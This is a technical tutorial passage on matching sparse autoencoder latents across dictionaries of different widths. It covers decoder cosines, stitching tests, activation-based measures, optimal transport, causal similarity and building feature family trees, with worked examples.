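*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proposes matching latents by optimal transport, which lets one latent have several partners but limits how much weight each partner can receive. Each latent's weight is proportional to its mean squared activation, and the weights in each dictionary add up to one. The transport plan moves the weight of one dictionary onto the other at the lowest total cost, where moving a unit of weight between two latents costs 2 − 2cos(wᵢ, nⱼ). An added penalty smooths the plan and makes it unique.

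Suppose a narrow latent holds 1% of the total weight and splits into two children with 0.6% and 0.4%. If these were the only latents, the plan would send 60% of the parent's weight to the first child and 40% to the second. In a full dictionary the fractions are less clean, because the plan allocates weight across all latents at once. It must also match wide latents that have no real counterpart, so a researcher needs to check the cost of each transfer as well as its size. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to a cost of 0.6. Computing the weights requires activations on a sample of text, so the method loses some of the speed advantage of decoder matching.

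### How high a cosine chance can produce

The largest of many cosines will be above zero even if the directions are random. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of m such cosines is approximately

√(2 ln(m) / d)

For 16,384 latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the formula gives a chance level of √(2 × 9.70 / 2,304) ≈ 0.09. This is slightly too high at this size, and a closer calculation gives 0.083. Width has little effect because it enters through a logarithm, so four times as many latents would raise the formula's value only from 0.092 to 0.098. Dimension has a larger effect, and the chance level is 0.13 for 768 latents in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

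Real decoder directions usually have higher maxima than this, even for latents without a counterpart. Bussmann and Leask describe a latent for "make sure" in a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents. They found no equivalent in their dictionary of 768, but the three nearest latents there have cosines of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30 with it. The first responds to words such as "suggest" and "note", the second to "surely" and "no doubt", and the third to "protect" and "security". All three are related to "make sure", but none has the same meaning.

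Real decoder directions are closer together than random ones partly because some latents have related meanings and partly because activations don't fill their space evenly. If the decoder directions of a 16,384-latent dictionary varied mostly within 200 of the 2,304 dimensions, the chance formula would give 0.31 instead of 0.09. Hedging, absorption and too low an L0 also add shared components to otherwise different latents.

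The formula therefore gives a lower limit for judging real matches. For a more realistic chance level, one can draw random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the narrow dictionary's decoder directions and find each wide latent's nearest match among them. Even this level would normally be well below the usual threshold of 0.7, so the threshold serves mainly to separate latents that carry new information from those that mostly repeat what the narrow dictionary already has, rather than to rule out coincidence. Making that distinction requires testing what the latents do.

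### SAE stitching

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight ReLU dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, doubling the width each time from 768 to 98,304. All used the same 300 million tokens and the same sparsity coefficient. L0 was 35.2 in the narrowest dictionary, 39.5 in the next, and between 42.4 and 43.9 in the rest, so the two narrowest are the least well matched in sparsity.

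The test adds latents from the wide dictionary to the narrow one, one at a time. The researcher takes the narrow dictionary's usual reconstruction, adds the wide latent's activation times its decoder direction, and measures the change in mean squared error. The error falls if the latent supplies something that was missing, and rises if the narrow dictionary already represented most of it, because the reconstruction then contains it twice.

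Running the insertion test on every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues sort wide latents into two classes by their maximum cosine similarity with the narrow dictionary. They call a latent novel if this maximum is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent if it is above. For the GPT-2 dictionaries they set the threshold at 0.7. The workshop version, *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, reports that this measure predicts a latent's class effectively.

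Bussmann and Leask give the counts for inserting each of 1,536 latents into the dictionary of 768:

| | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |
| Total | 909 | 627 | 1,536 |

The cosine threshold correctly predicts whether inserting a latent raises or lowers the error for 1,226 latents, or 80%. Predicting that every insertion lowers the error would be right 59% of the time, so the cosine adds useful but limited information. Only 4% of the latents below the threshold raised the error, but 32% of those above the threshold lowered it. A low cosine is therefore good evidence that a latent adds something new, while a high cosine is much weaker evidence that it adds nothing. The threshold classifies 43% of the wide dictionary's latents as novel, whereas the insertion test classifies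 59%.

Inserting all 657 novel latents lowered the narrow dictionary's error by almost 10%. The wide dictionary, with 1,536 latents, has an error 18% lower than the narrow one, with 768 (2.22 against 2.72), so the novel latents account for about half of the gap. The narrow dictionary's error is 0.589 higher when the "make sure" latent is active than when it is inactive, compared with 0.293 higher for the wide dictionary.

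Most of the novel latents seem to result from the change in width. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so 6% would count as novel.

### Swapping groups of latents

A reconstruction latent can be added to the narrow dictionary without duplication if its counterparts are removed. To find the counterparts, Leask and colleagues build a graph that connects each narrow latent to every wide latent whose cosine similarity with it exceeds the threshold. They then swap each connected group as a whole, removing all of its narrow latents and adding all of its wide ones. Swapping only part of a group could lose information. For example, if a parent latent split into three children and only one of them replaced it, the dictionary would lose the parent's contribution on the inputs of the other two.

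Most individual swaps raised the error, but almost all lowered L0, which fits the idea that the wide latents represent similar information more sparsely. The researchers then combined the two operations, starting from the 768-latent dictionary. They added the novel latents of the next width one by one, then swapped the connected groups, and repeated both steps up to a width of 12,288. In this sequence, both steps improved reconstruction on average. The additions raised L0, and the swaps generally lowered it.

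Some groups contain a wide latent that is close to several narrow ones. In the paper's example, a narrow dictionary has separate latents for colours and shapes, and a wider one has latents for combinations such as "blue square". If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and contribute equally, the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each. This is composition rather than one latent splitting into several, and it motivated meta-SAEs, which are trained to decompose the decoder directions themselves.

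Bussmann and Leask also used stitching to build new dictionaries. They started with the 768-latent dictionary, then went through the wider ones in order, adding each latent whose cosine similarity with every latent already collected was below 0.7. After they retrained the decoder, a stitched dictionary of about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. However, many more latents fire in the stitched dictionaries, which makes this comparison hard to interpret. A stitched dictionary of 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with about 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

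Without retraining, the stitched dictionaries got worse as they included latents from more widths. Latents with cosines just below 0.7 still overlap considerably, so inserting many of them can add too much of the same direction, even when each insertion helps on its own.

### Why the effect changes near 0.7

Bussmann and Leask call their threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because most latents switch from lowering the error to raising it around that point, and they note that it is close to 1/√2, or 0.707. A simple calculation shows why inserting a latent might leave the error unchanged at exactly 1/√2.

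Let r be the part of an activation vector that the narrow dictionary fails to reconstruct. Inserting a latent with activation f and unit direction d changes the squared error by

‖r − f d‖² − ‖r‖² = f² − 2f (r · d)

This is negative when r · d > f/2, so insertion helps if the narrow dictionary is missing more than half of what the latent writes.

Now suppose that f d really is part of the activation, and that the narrow dictionary has one latent with a cosine of c to d. If that latent fires at the best possible strength, c × f, it leaves f(1 − c²) missing along d. The change in error is then

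f² − 2f²(1 − c²) = f²(2c² − 1)

which is zero at c = 1/√2. At a cosine of 0.5, insertion lowers the error by 0.5f², and at 0.9 it raises the error by 0.62f².

In practice, a narrow latent with a cosine of 0.9 might fire on only some of the wide latent's inputs. If it fires on 30% of them and f is the same on every input, inserting the wide latent changes the error by an average of 0.3 × 0.62f² − 0.7 × f² ≈ −0.51f², so insertion helps despite the high cosine. The 281 reconstruction latents that lowered the error may include cases like this.

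Several narrow latents may also cover one wide latent between them. Two orthogonal narrow latents, each having a cosine of 0.6 with the wide latent, can together reconstruct 0.6² + 0.6² = 72% of its contribution. Inserting the wide latent then raises the error even though its maximum cosine is below 0.7.

Joint coverage could help explain why other dictionaries have a different threshold. Leask and colleagues repeated the test on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They found that the effect of insertion changed at a cosine of about 0.4. A single narrow latent at that cosine can cover only 16% of a wide latent's contribution, but four at right angles to one another can together cover 64%.

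A threshold of 0.7 would label many of the Gemma latents as novel even though inserting them tends to raise the error. A researcher with new dictionaries should therefore run the insertion test on a random sample of wide latents, set the threshold near the point where the effect changes sign, and report both kinds of labeling error at that threshold.

### Absorbing latents at the threshold

In the two-feature model of absorption, the child latent's decoder direction is f₂ + f₁ when absorption is complete. Its cosine with the parent direction f₁ is then 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, so the pair counts as a match.

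Slight changes to the model bring the cosine below 0.7. With a degree of absorption δ, it is δ/√(1 + δ²), which reaches 0.7 only at δ = 0.98. Other variations have similar effects:

| Child latent's decoder direction | Cosine with f₁ |
|---|---|
| Full absorption, f₂ + f₁ | 0.71 |
| Half absorption, f₂ + 0.5f₁ | 0.45 |
| Full absorption, child's own feature twice as strong, 2f₂ + f₁ | 0.45 |
| Full absorption of two unrelated parents, f₂ + f₁ + f₃ | 0.58 |

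In the toy run by Chanin and colleagues where the parent's strength varied, the cosine works out to about 0.61, which also falls short.

Stitching gives an equally unclear result for this geometry. Suppose the narrow dictionary has a working general latent for f₁ but no latent for f₂. On an input with both features, it reconstructs f₁ and misses f₂, so the squared error is 1. Inserting the wide dictionary's absorbing latent adds f₁ + f₂. The reconstruction now includes f₂ but contains f₁ twice, so the squared error is still 1 and the insertion test doesn't detect the new feature.

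In a real dictionary the cosine can be much lower. Chanin and colleagues report that the latent for "short" that absorbs "starts with S" in Gemma 2 2B has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe direction for that letter. This is slightly above the 0.09 that the formula gives for the best of 16,384 random directions, and far below either stitching threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.12 would catch this latent but also connect huge numbers of latents that merely have related meanings. Decoder cosines can therefore suggest candidates for absorption, but not count how many there are.

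### The same direction on different inputs

A high cosine shows that two latents write in nearly the same direction, but it doesn't show that they fire on the same inputs. Close matches in GPT-2 usually do, but *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that two latents can have a decoder cosine of 1 and never fire together, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. Two latents can also have a cosine of 0 and always fire together, with their activations in a fixed ratio.

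An ideal split is an example of the first case. Suppose two wide dictionaries trained with different seeds each split a base64 latent into one for letters and one for digits, and all four latents keep the original direction. The letter latent in one dictionary then has a cosine of 1 with both latents in the other, so decoder direction can't identify the correct match. The second case can arise when two features with orthogonal directions always occur together. If each dictionary has a separate latent for each feature, the first feature's latent in one dictionary fires identically to the second feature's latent in the other, even though their decoder directions are unrelated.

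For absorption, the match between the general latents is the most misleading. In the two-feature model, a general latent that has stopped firing on "short" still has a cosine of 1 with one that fires on every word beginning with S. The cosine would still be 1 if the first latent also stopped firing on "snake", "sugar" and a hundred other words.

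## Matching latents by when they fire

To find gaps such as a general latent that has stopped firing on "short", a researcher runs both dictionaries on the same text and compares the latents' activations token by token. A researcher can't find these gaps from decoder directions. The results depend on the text, so a study should describe its sample along with its scores.

### Five measures on one sample

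For a given token, let hⱼ be the activation of latent j in one dictionary and hₖ the activation of latent k in the other. Let nⱼ and nₖ be the numbers of tokens on which each latent fires, and nⱼₖ the number on which both fire.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Activation cosine | Σ hⱼhₖ / √(Σ hⱼ² × Σ hₖ²) |
| Correlation | the same, after subtracting each latent's mean activation |
| Jaccard overlap | nⱼₖ / (nⱼ + nₖ − nⱼₖ) |
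| Rate of j given k | nⱼₖ / nₖ |
| Rate of k given j | nⱼₖ / nⱼ |

The activation cosine runs from 0 to 1 because activations are never negative. It is 1 when two latents fire on the same tokens with proportional strength.

Latents that fire often can have a high activation cosine by chance, and correlation corrects for this. Two unrelated latents that each fire on half of all tokens, always at strength 1, have an activation cosine of 0.5 but a correlation of 0. If each fires on only 1% of tokens, the chance cosine is 0.01, so the correction hardly matters. In the smallest dictionaries in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* by Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 16 of 64 latents fire on every token. The best one-to-one pairing between seeds has a mean activation cosine of 0.57 and a mean correlation of 0.48.

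The other three measures count firings regardless of strength. For a parent and a child, the two rates are P(parent fires | child fires) and P(child fires | parent fires). If all activations are equally strong, the activation cosine is the square root of the product of the two rates. Rates of 1 and 0.25, where one latent fires only when the other does, therefore give a cosine of 0.5. Two rates of 0.5, where each latent fires half the time the other does, give the same cosine.

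Jaccard overlap also merges the two rates into one number. The overlap coefficient, which *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists among its measures for latents, divides nⱼₖ by the smaller of nⱼ and nₖ. *Constructing Social Networks From Binary Data* (2018), which applies the coefficient to data such as politicians' votes, notes that this equals the larger of the two rates. The coefficient is 1 for any child that fires only with its parent, but it doesn't show which latent is the child. Reporting both rates avoids these problems.

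### What a split looks like

Take an ideal split into four children, each of which takes over a quarter of the parent's squared activation. Every child has a decoder cosine of 1 with the parent. If m is the parent's mean squared activation, the mean product of the parent's activation and one child's is m/4, and the activation cosine is

(m/4) / √(m × m/4) = 0.5

A child with a share s of the parent's squared activation has an activation cosine of √s with the parent. If the four children fire equally often, P(parent fires | child fires) is 1 and P(child fires | parent fires) is 0.25 for each child. This combination is the typical sign of splitting.

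In the four-way split, a threshold of 0.7 on the activation cosine would reject all four children, because a child needs 49% of the parent's squared activation to pass. The threshold can therefore determine whether a latent appears to survive a change of width. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matches a dictionary to larger ones by finding the largest set of one-to-one pairs above a chosen similarity, using either decoder directions or correlated activations. At the same 0.7 threshold, matching by decoder cosine would count the narrow latent as still present, while matching by activation cosine would count it as lost.

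A researcher can check a suspected split by adding up the children's activations and comparing the sum with the parent's activations. In the example, the sum has an activation cosine of 1 with the parent.

The rate P(parent fires | child fires) has to be compared with how often the parent fires overall. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens will fire on about 40% of the tokens where any unrelated latent fires. A rate of 0.45 would therefore be weak evidence of a parent-child relation for this latent, but strong evidence for one that fires on 0.1% of tokens.

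Children of a clean split should rarely fire together. A high Jaccard overlap between them suggests that the wide dictionary has learned nearly the same latent twice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats an overlap above 0.5 between siblings as a sign of possible redundancy. About 1,700 latents in a dictionary for the image model CLIP overlapped this much with their closest sibling, as did about 700 in a dictionary for DINO, another image model. Most were at the lower levels of the hierarchy, where the latents are most specific.

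### What absorption looks like

In the two-feature example from section 1, the general feature is active on 25% of tokens and the specific one on 5%. Suppose the narrow dictionary has a general latent that fires on all of that 25%, and absorption is complete in the wide dictionary. The wide dictionary's general latent then fires on 20% of tokens, and the absorbing latent fires on the other 5%.

| Pair | Decoder cosine | Activation cosine | Jaccard | Rate of first given second | Rate of second given first |
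|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow general, wide general | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Narrow general, absorbing | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Wide general, absorbing | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the wide dictionary, the absorbing latent never fires on the same token as its parent. Without absorption, the parent would fire on every token where the absorbing latent fires, and their Jaccard overlap would be 0.20.

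An overlap of zero proves little by itself, because most pairs of unrelated latents never fire together. The stronger evidence is that the narrow general latent fires on all the child's tokens while the wide general latent fires on none of them. This comparison is only reliable if the narrow latent tracks the general feature well.

The activation cosine between the two general latents detects absorption poorly. If the wide latent has lost a share φ of the squared activation, the cosine is √(1 − φ), so it is still 0.89 after a 20% loss and about 0.71 after a 50% loss. By contrast, the rate in the last column falls in proportion to the lost firings.

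An uneven split can produce the same firing pattern as absorption. If a narrow latent splits into two children with 80% and 20% of its tokens, every activation measure takes the values in the table. The decoder directions differ, because the smaller child of an ideal split has a cosine of 1 with the parent, while the absorbing latent has a cosine of 0.71. Real children also differ somewhat in direction from their parent, so these measures can't always separate the two cases.

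Partial absorption is harder to detect with firing rates because a weakened parent latent still counts as firing. A researcher can instead divide the parent's mean activation on tokens where the child fires by its mean activation on other tokens where the general feature is present. In the toy experiment with partial absorption, this ratio would be 0.22, while P(parent fires | child fires) would stay at 1.

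### How much text rare latents need

A large sample of text may still contain little evidence about a rare latent, because the precision of a firing rate depends on how often the latents fire. A child that fires on one token in 100,000 fires about 100 times in 10 million tokens. If its parent never fires on those 100 tokens, the true rate at which the parent fires with the child could still be as high as about 3%, since a standard approximation gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n when there are no joint firings in n opportunities. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 child firings, or 30 million tokens.

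*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) used 10 million tokens to compute correlations between latents in adjacent layers, because using 100 million changed the correlations by only 0.00019 on average across about 6 billion pairs. Most of those pairs are unrelated, so the average is weak evidence of accuracy for a rare parent and child. The study also counted 10 or fewer joint firings as zero, so a child that fired only 10 times, always with its parent, would appear never to fire with it.

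The program can process text in batches, updating the sums and counts after each batch and then discarding the activations, which would be impractical to store at this scale. If 64 latents in each dictionary fire on a token, that token changes the joint totals of only 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs.

The number of documents matters as well as the number of tokens. A latent that fires 300 times in three documents about the same court case provides much less evidence than one that fires once in each of 300 documents. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore estimate uncertainty by resampling whole documents. In a simulation where one document in 200 belonged to a rare but influential type, their nominal 95% confidence bands for a set of transport results contained the true values in 27.5% of samples of 64 documents. Coverage rose to 72% with 256 documents, 92.5% with 1,024 and 93.5% with 4,096. Most of the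 64-document samples contained no document of the rare type, so resampling them could not produce one.

### Why decoder and activation similarity usually agree

Bricken and colleagues compared latents by their activations. Leask and colleagues used decoder cosines for stitching and checked how closely the two measures agree for their GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents. Above a decoder cosine of 0.5, one measure accounted for 87% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.87).

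Yet Suvorikova and colleagues' proof, mentioned in the previous section, uses two constructions to show that neither measure constrains the other. In the first, every activation vector is a multiple z of a single direction g. One latent fires when z is at most 2 and another when z is above 2, so they never fire together, but both write along g. In the second, the activation vector is z(g₁ + g₂), where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. One latent writes zg₁ and another writes zg₂, so they always fire together.

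These results are compatible because the proof shows what is possible, while the GPT-2 comparison shows what training produced in one case. Training discourages the second construction because, with an L1 penalty and decoder columns of length one, the two latents add 2z to the penalty, while a single latent pointing along g₁ + g₂ would add only about 1.41z. Training also links each latent's encoder to its decoder, since a latent lowers the error only if it fires where its direction is needed.

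The penalty does not similarly protect against latents that share a direction but fire on different inputs. A single ReLU unit couldn't switch off just because z rose above 2, but the children of a split can fire in different contexts by responding to other parts of the activation vector. An ideal split of this kind leaves the training loss unchanged (see section 1).

Leask and colleagues' figure comes from a single doubling of width, which adds few latents for each narrow latent to split into. A latent that split evenly into 16 children would have a decoder cosine of 1 with each of them but an activation cosine of only 0.25. Their figure is therefore weak evidence that the two measures agree across large differences in width.

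The measures can also disagree in trained dictionaries of equal width. In the 64-latent dictionaries of Suvorikova and colleagues, only 1.1% of latents had a match in another seed with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, while 29% to 31% had a match by activation cosine, depending on the topic of the text. These dictionaries are tiny and their latents fire unusually often, so the size of the gap may differ in larger ones. *The Geometry of Concepts* found that latents with more similar decoder directions tend to fire together more, but that the relation was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12.

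A latent may also have the right direction but hardly ever fire. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a latent in a TopK dictionary can learn a decoder direction that matches a known feature, while other latents are almost always selected as the k active ones instead. Comparing decoder directions would count this latent as a match.

A practical compromise is to find candidate pairs by decoder direction and then check their activations. *Beyond SAEs* does this for dictionaries of equal width by correlating the activations of each matched pair across images. When the widths differ, the researcher should keep several candidates for each latent in the narrower dictionary, because its best match may be only one of the latents it split into.

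### Comparing whole dictionaries by optimal transport

Pairwise scores don't show how all the latents in one dictionary share the counterparts available in the other. The optimal-transport method of Suvorikova and colleagues, which the previous section described with costs based on decoder directions, can also use activation cosines. It has four steps:

1. **Weights.** As before, a latent's weight is its mean squared activation, or energy, divided by the total for its dictionary. Call the weights aⱼ in one dictionary and bₖ in the other.
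2. **Costs.** Put the activation cosine ρⱼₖ in place of the decoder cosine, so that cⱼₖ = 2(1 − ρⱼₖ). The cost is 0 for latents that fire in exact proportion and 2 for latents that never fire together.
3. **Plan.** Find a table P of non-negative numbers whose rows add up to the weights aⱼ and whose columns add up to the weights bₖ. Among all such tables, choose the one that minimises Σ cⱼₖPⱼₖ plus a penalty with coefficient ε. The penalty grows as P moves away from the table with entries aⱼbₖ, so a larger ε spreads each latent's weight over more partners.
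4. **Fractions.** Divide Pⱼₖ by aⱼ to get the fraction of latent j's weight that goes to latent k. Divide it by bₖ to get the fraction of latent k's weight that comes from latent j.

The two fractions can differ greatly. If latent j has a weight of 0.01, latent k has a weight of 0.02 and the plan moves 0.006 between them, that is 60% of latent j's weight but 30% of latent k's. The total cost Σ cⱼₖPⱼₖ measures how much the two dictionaries differ overall, and it is exactly the sum of the contributions from individual latents.

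In the four-way split, each child receives 25% of the parent's weight. Each transfer has a cost of 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, half the maximum, even though the children together do exactly what the parent did. With decoder costs, the same split would have a cost of zero. A high total cost between a narrow and a wide dictionary could therefore reflect clean splitting instead of missing information.

Suvorikova and colleagues also show that if latents split ideally between widths A and B and again between B and C, multiplying the fractions from the two stages gives the same result as comparing A with C directly, provided ε is close to zero.

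Their absorption model compares one dictionary that has separate general and specific latents with another that has a remaining general latent and an absorbing one. With the numbers from the two-feature example, the energies in the first dictionary are 0.25 and 0.05. In the second they are 0.20 and 0.10, because the absorbing latent carries both features. As ε approaches zero, the plan becomes:

| | Remaining general | Absorbing | Total |
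|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.833 |
| Specific | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Total | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |

The general latent transfers 0.167/0.833 = 20% of its weight to the absorbing latent. This equals the share of the general latent's energy that the absorbing latent has taken over.

The result depends on the first dictionary having a latent for the specific feature, which a narrow dictionary may lack. If the first dictionary has only the general latent, the column totals force the plan to transfer 33% to the absorbing latent, although the true share is still 20%.

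In full dictionaries, latents without a real counterpart also distort the fractions. If entirely new latents hold 10% of the energy in a wide dictionary, the plan must assign 10% of the narrow dictionary's weight to them. Versions of optimal transport that leave some weight unmatched may work better for comparing dictionaries of different widths. The paper extends one of its stability results to such plans but doesn't test them on trained dictionaries.

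### Results for dictionaries of equal width

The paper's experiments all compare dictionaries of equal width that differ in their random seed. These experiments provide something like a seed baseline for the method, but the method still needs to be tested across widths.

The main experiment used five 64-latent TopK dictionaries of TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. In one example, two latents from different seeds both fire most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's weight. Words from the researchers' list of family terms accounted for 81% of the first latent's energy on these stories and 54% of the second's. The second latent seems broader, so the pair resembles a child and its parent even though the dictionaries have the same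 width.

The mean transport cost between seeds was 2.6% higher on 768 stories about families (1.054) than on 768 about animals (1.028), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.023 to 0.030 for the absolute difference. Changes in each latent's energy accounted for 64% of the difference, and changes in which latents fired together accounted for the other 36%. With 20 seeds instead of five, the transport cost was higher on family stories for all 190 pairs of dictionaries.

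The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, with dictionaries of 3,072 and 6,144 latents. With ten seeds at the smaller width, none of the three models showed a clear difference in mean cost between animal and family stories. But individual matches still changed between the two topics. Across the six combinations of model and width, between 55 and 73 of the 120 tested fractions differed significantly.

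Latents with little energy accounted for a large share of the cost. In the larger models, the strongest latents, which held about half the total energy, accounted for 16–29% of the cost, while the weakest, which held about 10%, accounted for 28–40%. The strongest group was very small, with 6 to 11 latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries, many of which fire on punctuation and common function words.

This matters for studies of splitting because a child latent has less energy than its parent. The latents of most interest are likely to be in the group that differs most across seeds relative to its energy weight, while a few latents that fire often dominate the energy weights. Researchers should look at the fractions for individual families as well as any energy-weighted average.

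The coefficient ε also affects the results. At ε = 0.30, comparing a TinyStories-1M dictionary with itself gave a cost of about 0.38 instead of zero, because the penalty spreads weight away from the identical latent. At ε = 0.10, the plan kept 99.8% of the weight on identical latents in TinyStories-1M, but only 28–29% in Pythia-160M. A fraction of 30% between two Pythia latents would therefore be hard to interpret. Comparing each dictionary with itself beforehand shows how much spreading comes from the method.

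### Transport between contexts

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses transport to calculate a separate distance for each pair of latents. It moves weight between the tokens on which the two latents fire, rather than between latents.

For each latent, the method selects the tokens with the highest activations and weights each token in proportion to its activation. If it selects two tokens with activations of 3 and 1, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. It represents each token by the language model's activation vector at that position. The distance between two latents is the optimal transport distance between their weighted sets of vectors, meaning the least total movement of weight needed to turn one set into the other. The method then matches each latent with the nearest latent in the other dictionary.

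Two latents can therefore be close without firing on any of the same tokens, if they fire in similar contexts. This could help group the children of one parent, which have an activation cosine of zero with one another. It is less suitable for measuring absorption, because the strongest activations of a general latent usually don't show the inputs where it fails to fire.

Cao and colleagues designed the method mainly to match latents between layers. They asked a language model to judge, from short descriptions, whether matched latents had similar meanings. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, it judged 58.6% of their matches to be similar, compared with 20.4% of matches made by decoder cosine. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the figures were 68.2% and 66.2%, which are too close to distinguish given the reported uncertainty.

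When latents in the Gemma experiments were replaced with their matches, the language model's prediction loss was almost the same under both methods, at about 2.748. The large difference in judged meaning therefore didn't measurably change how well the matched latents could substitute for each other.

One test used a single layer, where decoder directions are easier to compare. The researchers chose latents that respond to particular sums of two digits. Volunteers ranked the matches without knowing which method had produced them, and clearly preferred those from the transport method. The paper does not include a test of matching between dictionaries of different widths.

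### Matching by effect on the output

Researchers can also match latents by their effect on the language model's output. They remove latent j's contribution hⱼdⱼ from the activation vector, run the rest of the model and record the change in the output scores. They then do the same for latent k and calculate the cosine between the two sets of changes over the whole sample. Suvorikova and colleagues call this causal similarity.

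If the rest of the model acted as a fixed linear map J, the causal similarity would be

activation cosine × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The causal similarity could then never exceed the activation cosine in magnitude. In the four-way split, each child would have a causal similarity of 0.5 with the parent. An absorbing latent would have a causal similarity of 0 with the general latent in its own dictionary. For a suspected split, it is therefore better to compare the effect of removing the parent with that of removing all its children together. In the ideal case, these effects are identical.

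Causal similarity adds information about which parts of a direction the model uses. Let u and v be orthogonal unit vectors. Two latents that write along u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v have a decoder cosine of 0.98, but if later layers respond only to v, the latents have opposite effects on the output. Latents with unrelated decoder directions can also have the same effect, if J maps both directions to the same change in the output.

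Language models are not linear, so the formula is an approximation. It works best when the contribution being removed is small. Calculating effects from gradients avoids running the model separately for every latent, but it can miss changes that only appear when the whole contribution is removed.

Suvorikova and colleagues construct an absorption example in which the general and specific features push the output in opposite directions. When transport uses causal costs in this example, the fraction transferred from the general latent to the absorbing latent no longer equals the absorbed share.

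Tests on trained dictionaries suggest that output effects should be checked separately. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a correlation of 0.657 between how closely a latent's decoder direction matched its target and how specific the effect of removing it was, so the decoder cosine accounted for less than half of the variation in specificity. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests matched latents from different seeds of dictionaries for the image model DINOv2. The share of pairs that passed its output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The paper recommends reporting this share alongside the share with a high decoder cosine, and screening pairs by their error at the layer itself before running the output test, which takes more compute.

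## Building feature family trees across widths

With dictionaries of three or more widths, a researcher can chain pairwise matches to follow a general latent as it splits, splits again or disappears. Researchers usually draw the result as a family tree, with the narrowest dictionary at the top. Two people can build quite different trees from the same dictionaries, because several choices affect the tree's shape.

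### The procedure

1. Choose a similarity. Decoder cosine misses children whose directions have moved away from the parent's. The rate P(parent fires | child fires) can find them, but it gives many false children to any latent that fires very often.
2. Draw candidate edges. For each wide latent, list the five or ten most similar latents in the next narrower dictionary. Starting from the narrow side and keeping only the best match would give every narrow latent one child, so the tree would never branch.
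3. Decide whether edges may skip a width. Without such edges, a branch breaks wherever the middle dictionary happens to lack a latent. With them, the tree contains duplicate routes that need pruning.
4. Set a threshold. A high one produces many short trees and isolated latents, while a low one joins unrelated families.
5. Direct each edge from the narrower dictionary to the wider one. This assumes that the narrower latent is more general, so check that it fires more often and covers most of the other's firings. If two latents fire on almost the same tokens, treat them as one latent that survived the change of width.
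6. Decide how many parents a latent may have. Keeping only the best match gives separate trees. Keeping every match above the threshold gives a graph in which branches can rejoin.
7. Prune dead latents, edges that fail a test on activations, and edges that duplicate a longer route.
8. Label the latents last, from the text on which they fire. Someone who has already read the labels will be tempted to keep the edges that sound right.

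Cosine similarity decreases along a branch. If each of two steps has a cosine of 0.7 and the changes at the two steps are unrelated, the top and bottom latents have a cosine of 0.49. In the worst case it is about zero, because a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46° and two such angles can add up to just over 90°. A grandchild may therefore barely resemble its grandparent even though every edge between them passed the threshold.

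### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The narrow dictionary has two latents, the middle one three and the wide one four. The decoder cosines between the narrow and middle dictionaries are:

| Middle latent | Physics | Famous people |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Famous scientists | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Politicians | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Between the middle and wide dictionaries they are:

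| Wide latent | Astronomy | Famous scientists | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black holes | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Einstein | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Presidents | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Sewing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Four rules for drawing edges give four different structures:

| Rule | Edges | Separate groups | Parents of "Einstein" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best parent only, threshold 0.7 | 5 | 4 | Famous scientists |
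| Best parent only, threshold 0.5 | 6 | 3 | Famous scientists |
| All parents, threshold 0.5 | 8 | 2 | Famous scientists, astronomy |
| All parents, threshold 0.35 | 10 | 2 | Famous scientists, astronomy |

Under the first rule, "famous scientists" has no parent and starts a new tree. The second rule puts it only under "physics", although its similarity to "famous people" is almost as high. The third keeps both parents, so everything except "sewing" becomes one connected group. The fourth adds two edges that make no sense as parent-child links, placing "black holes" and "presidents" under "famous scientists".

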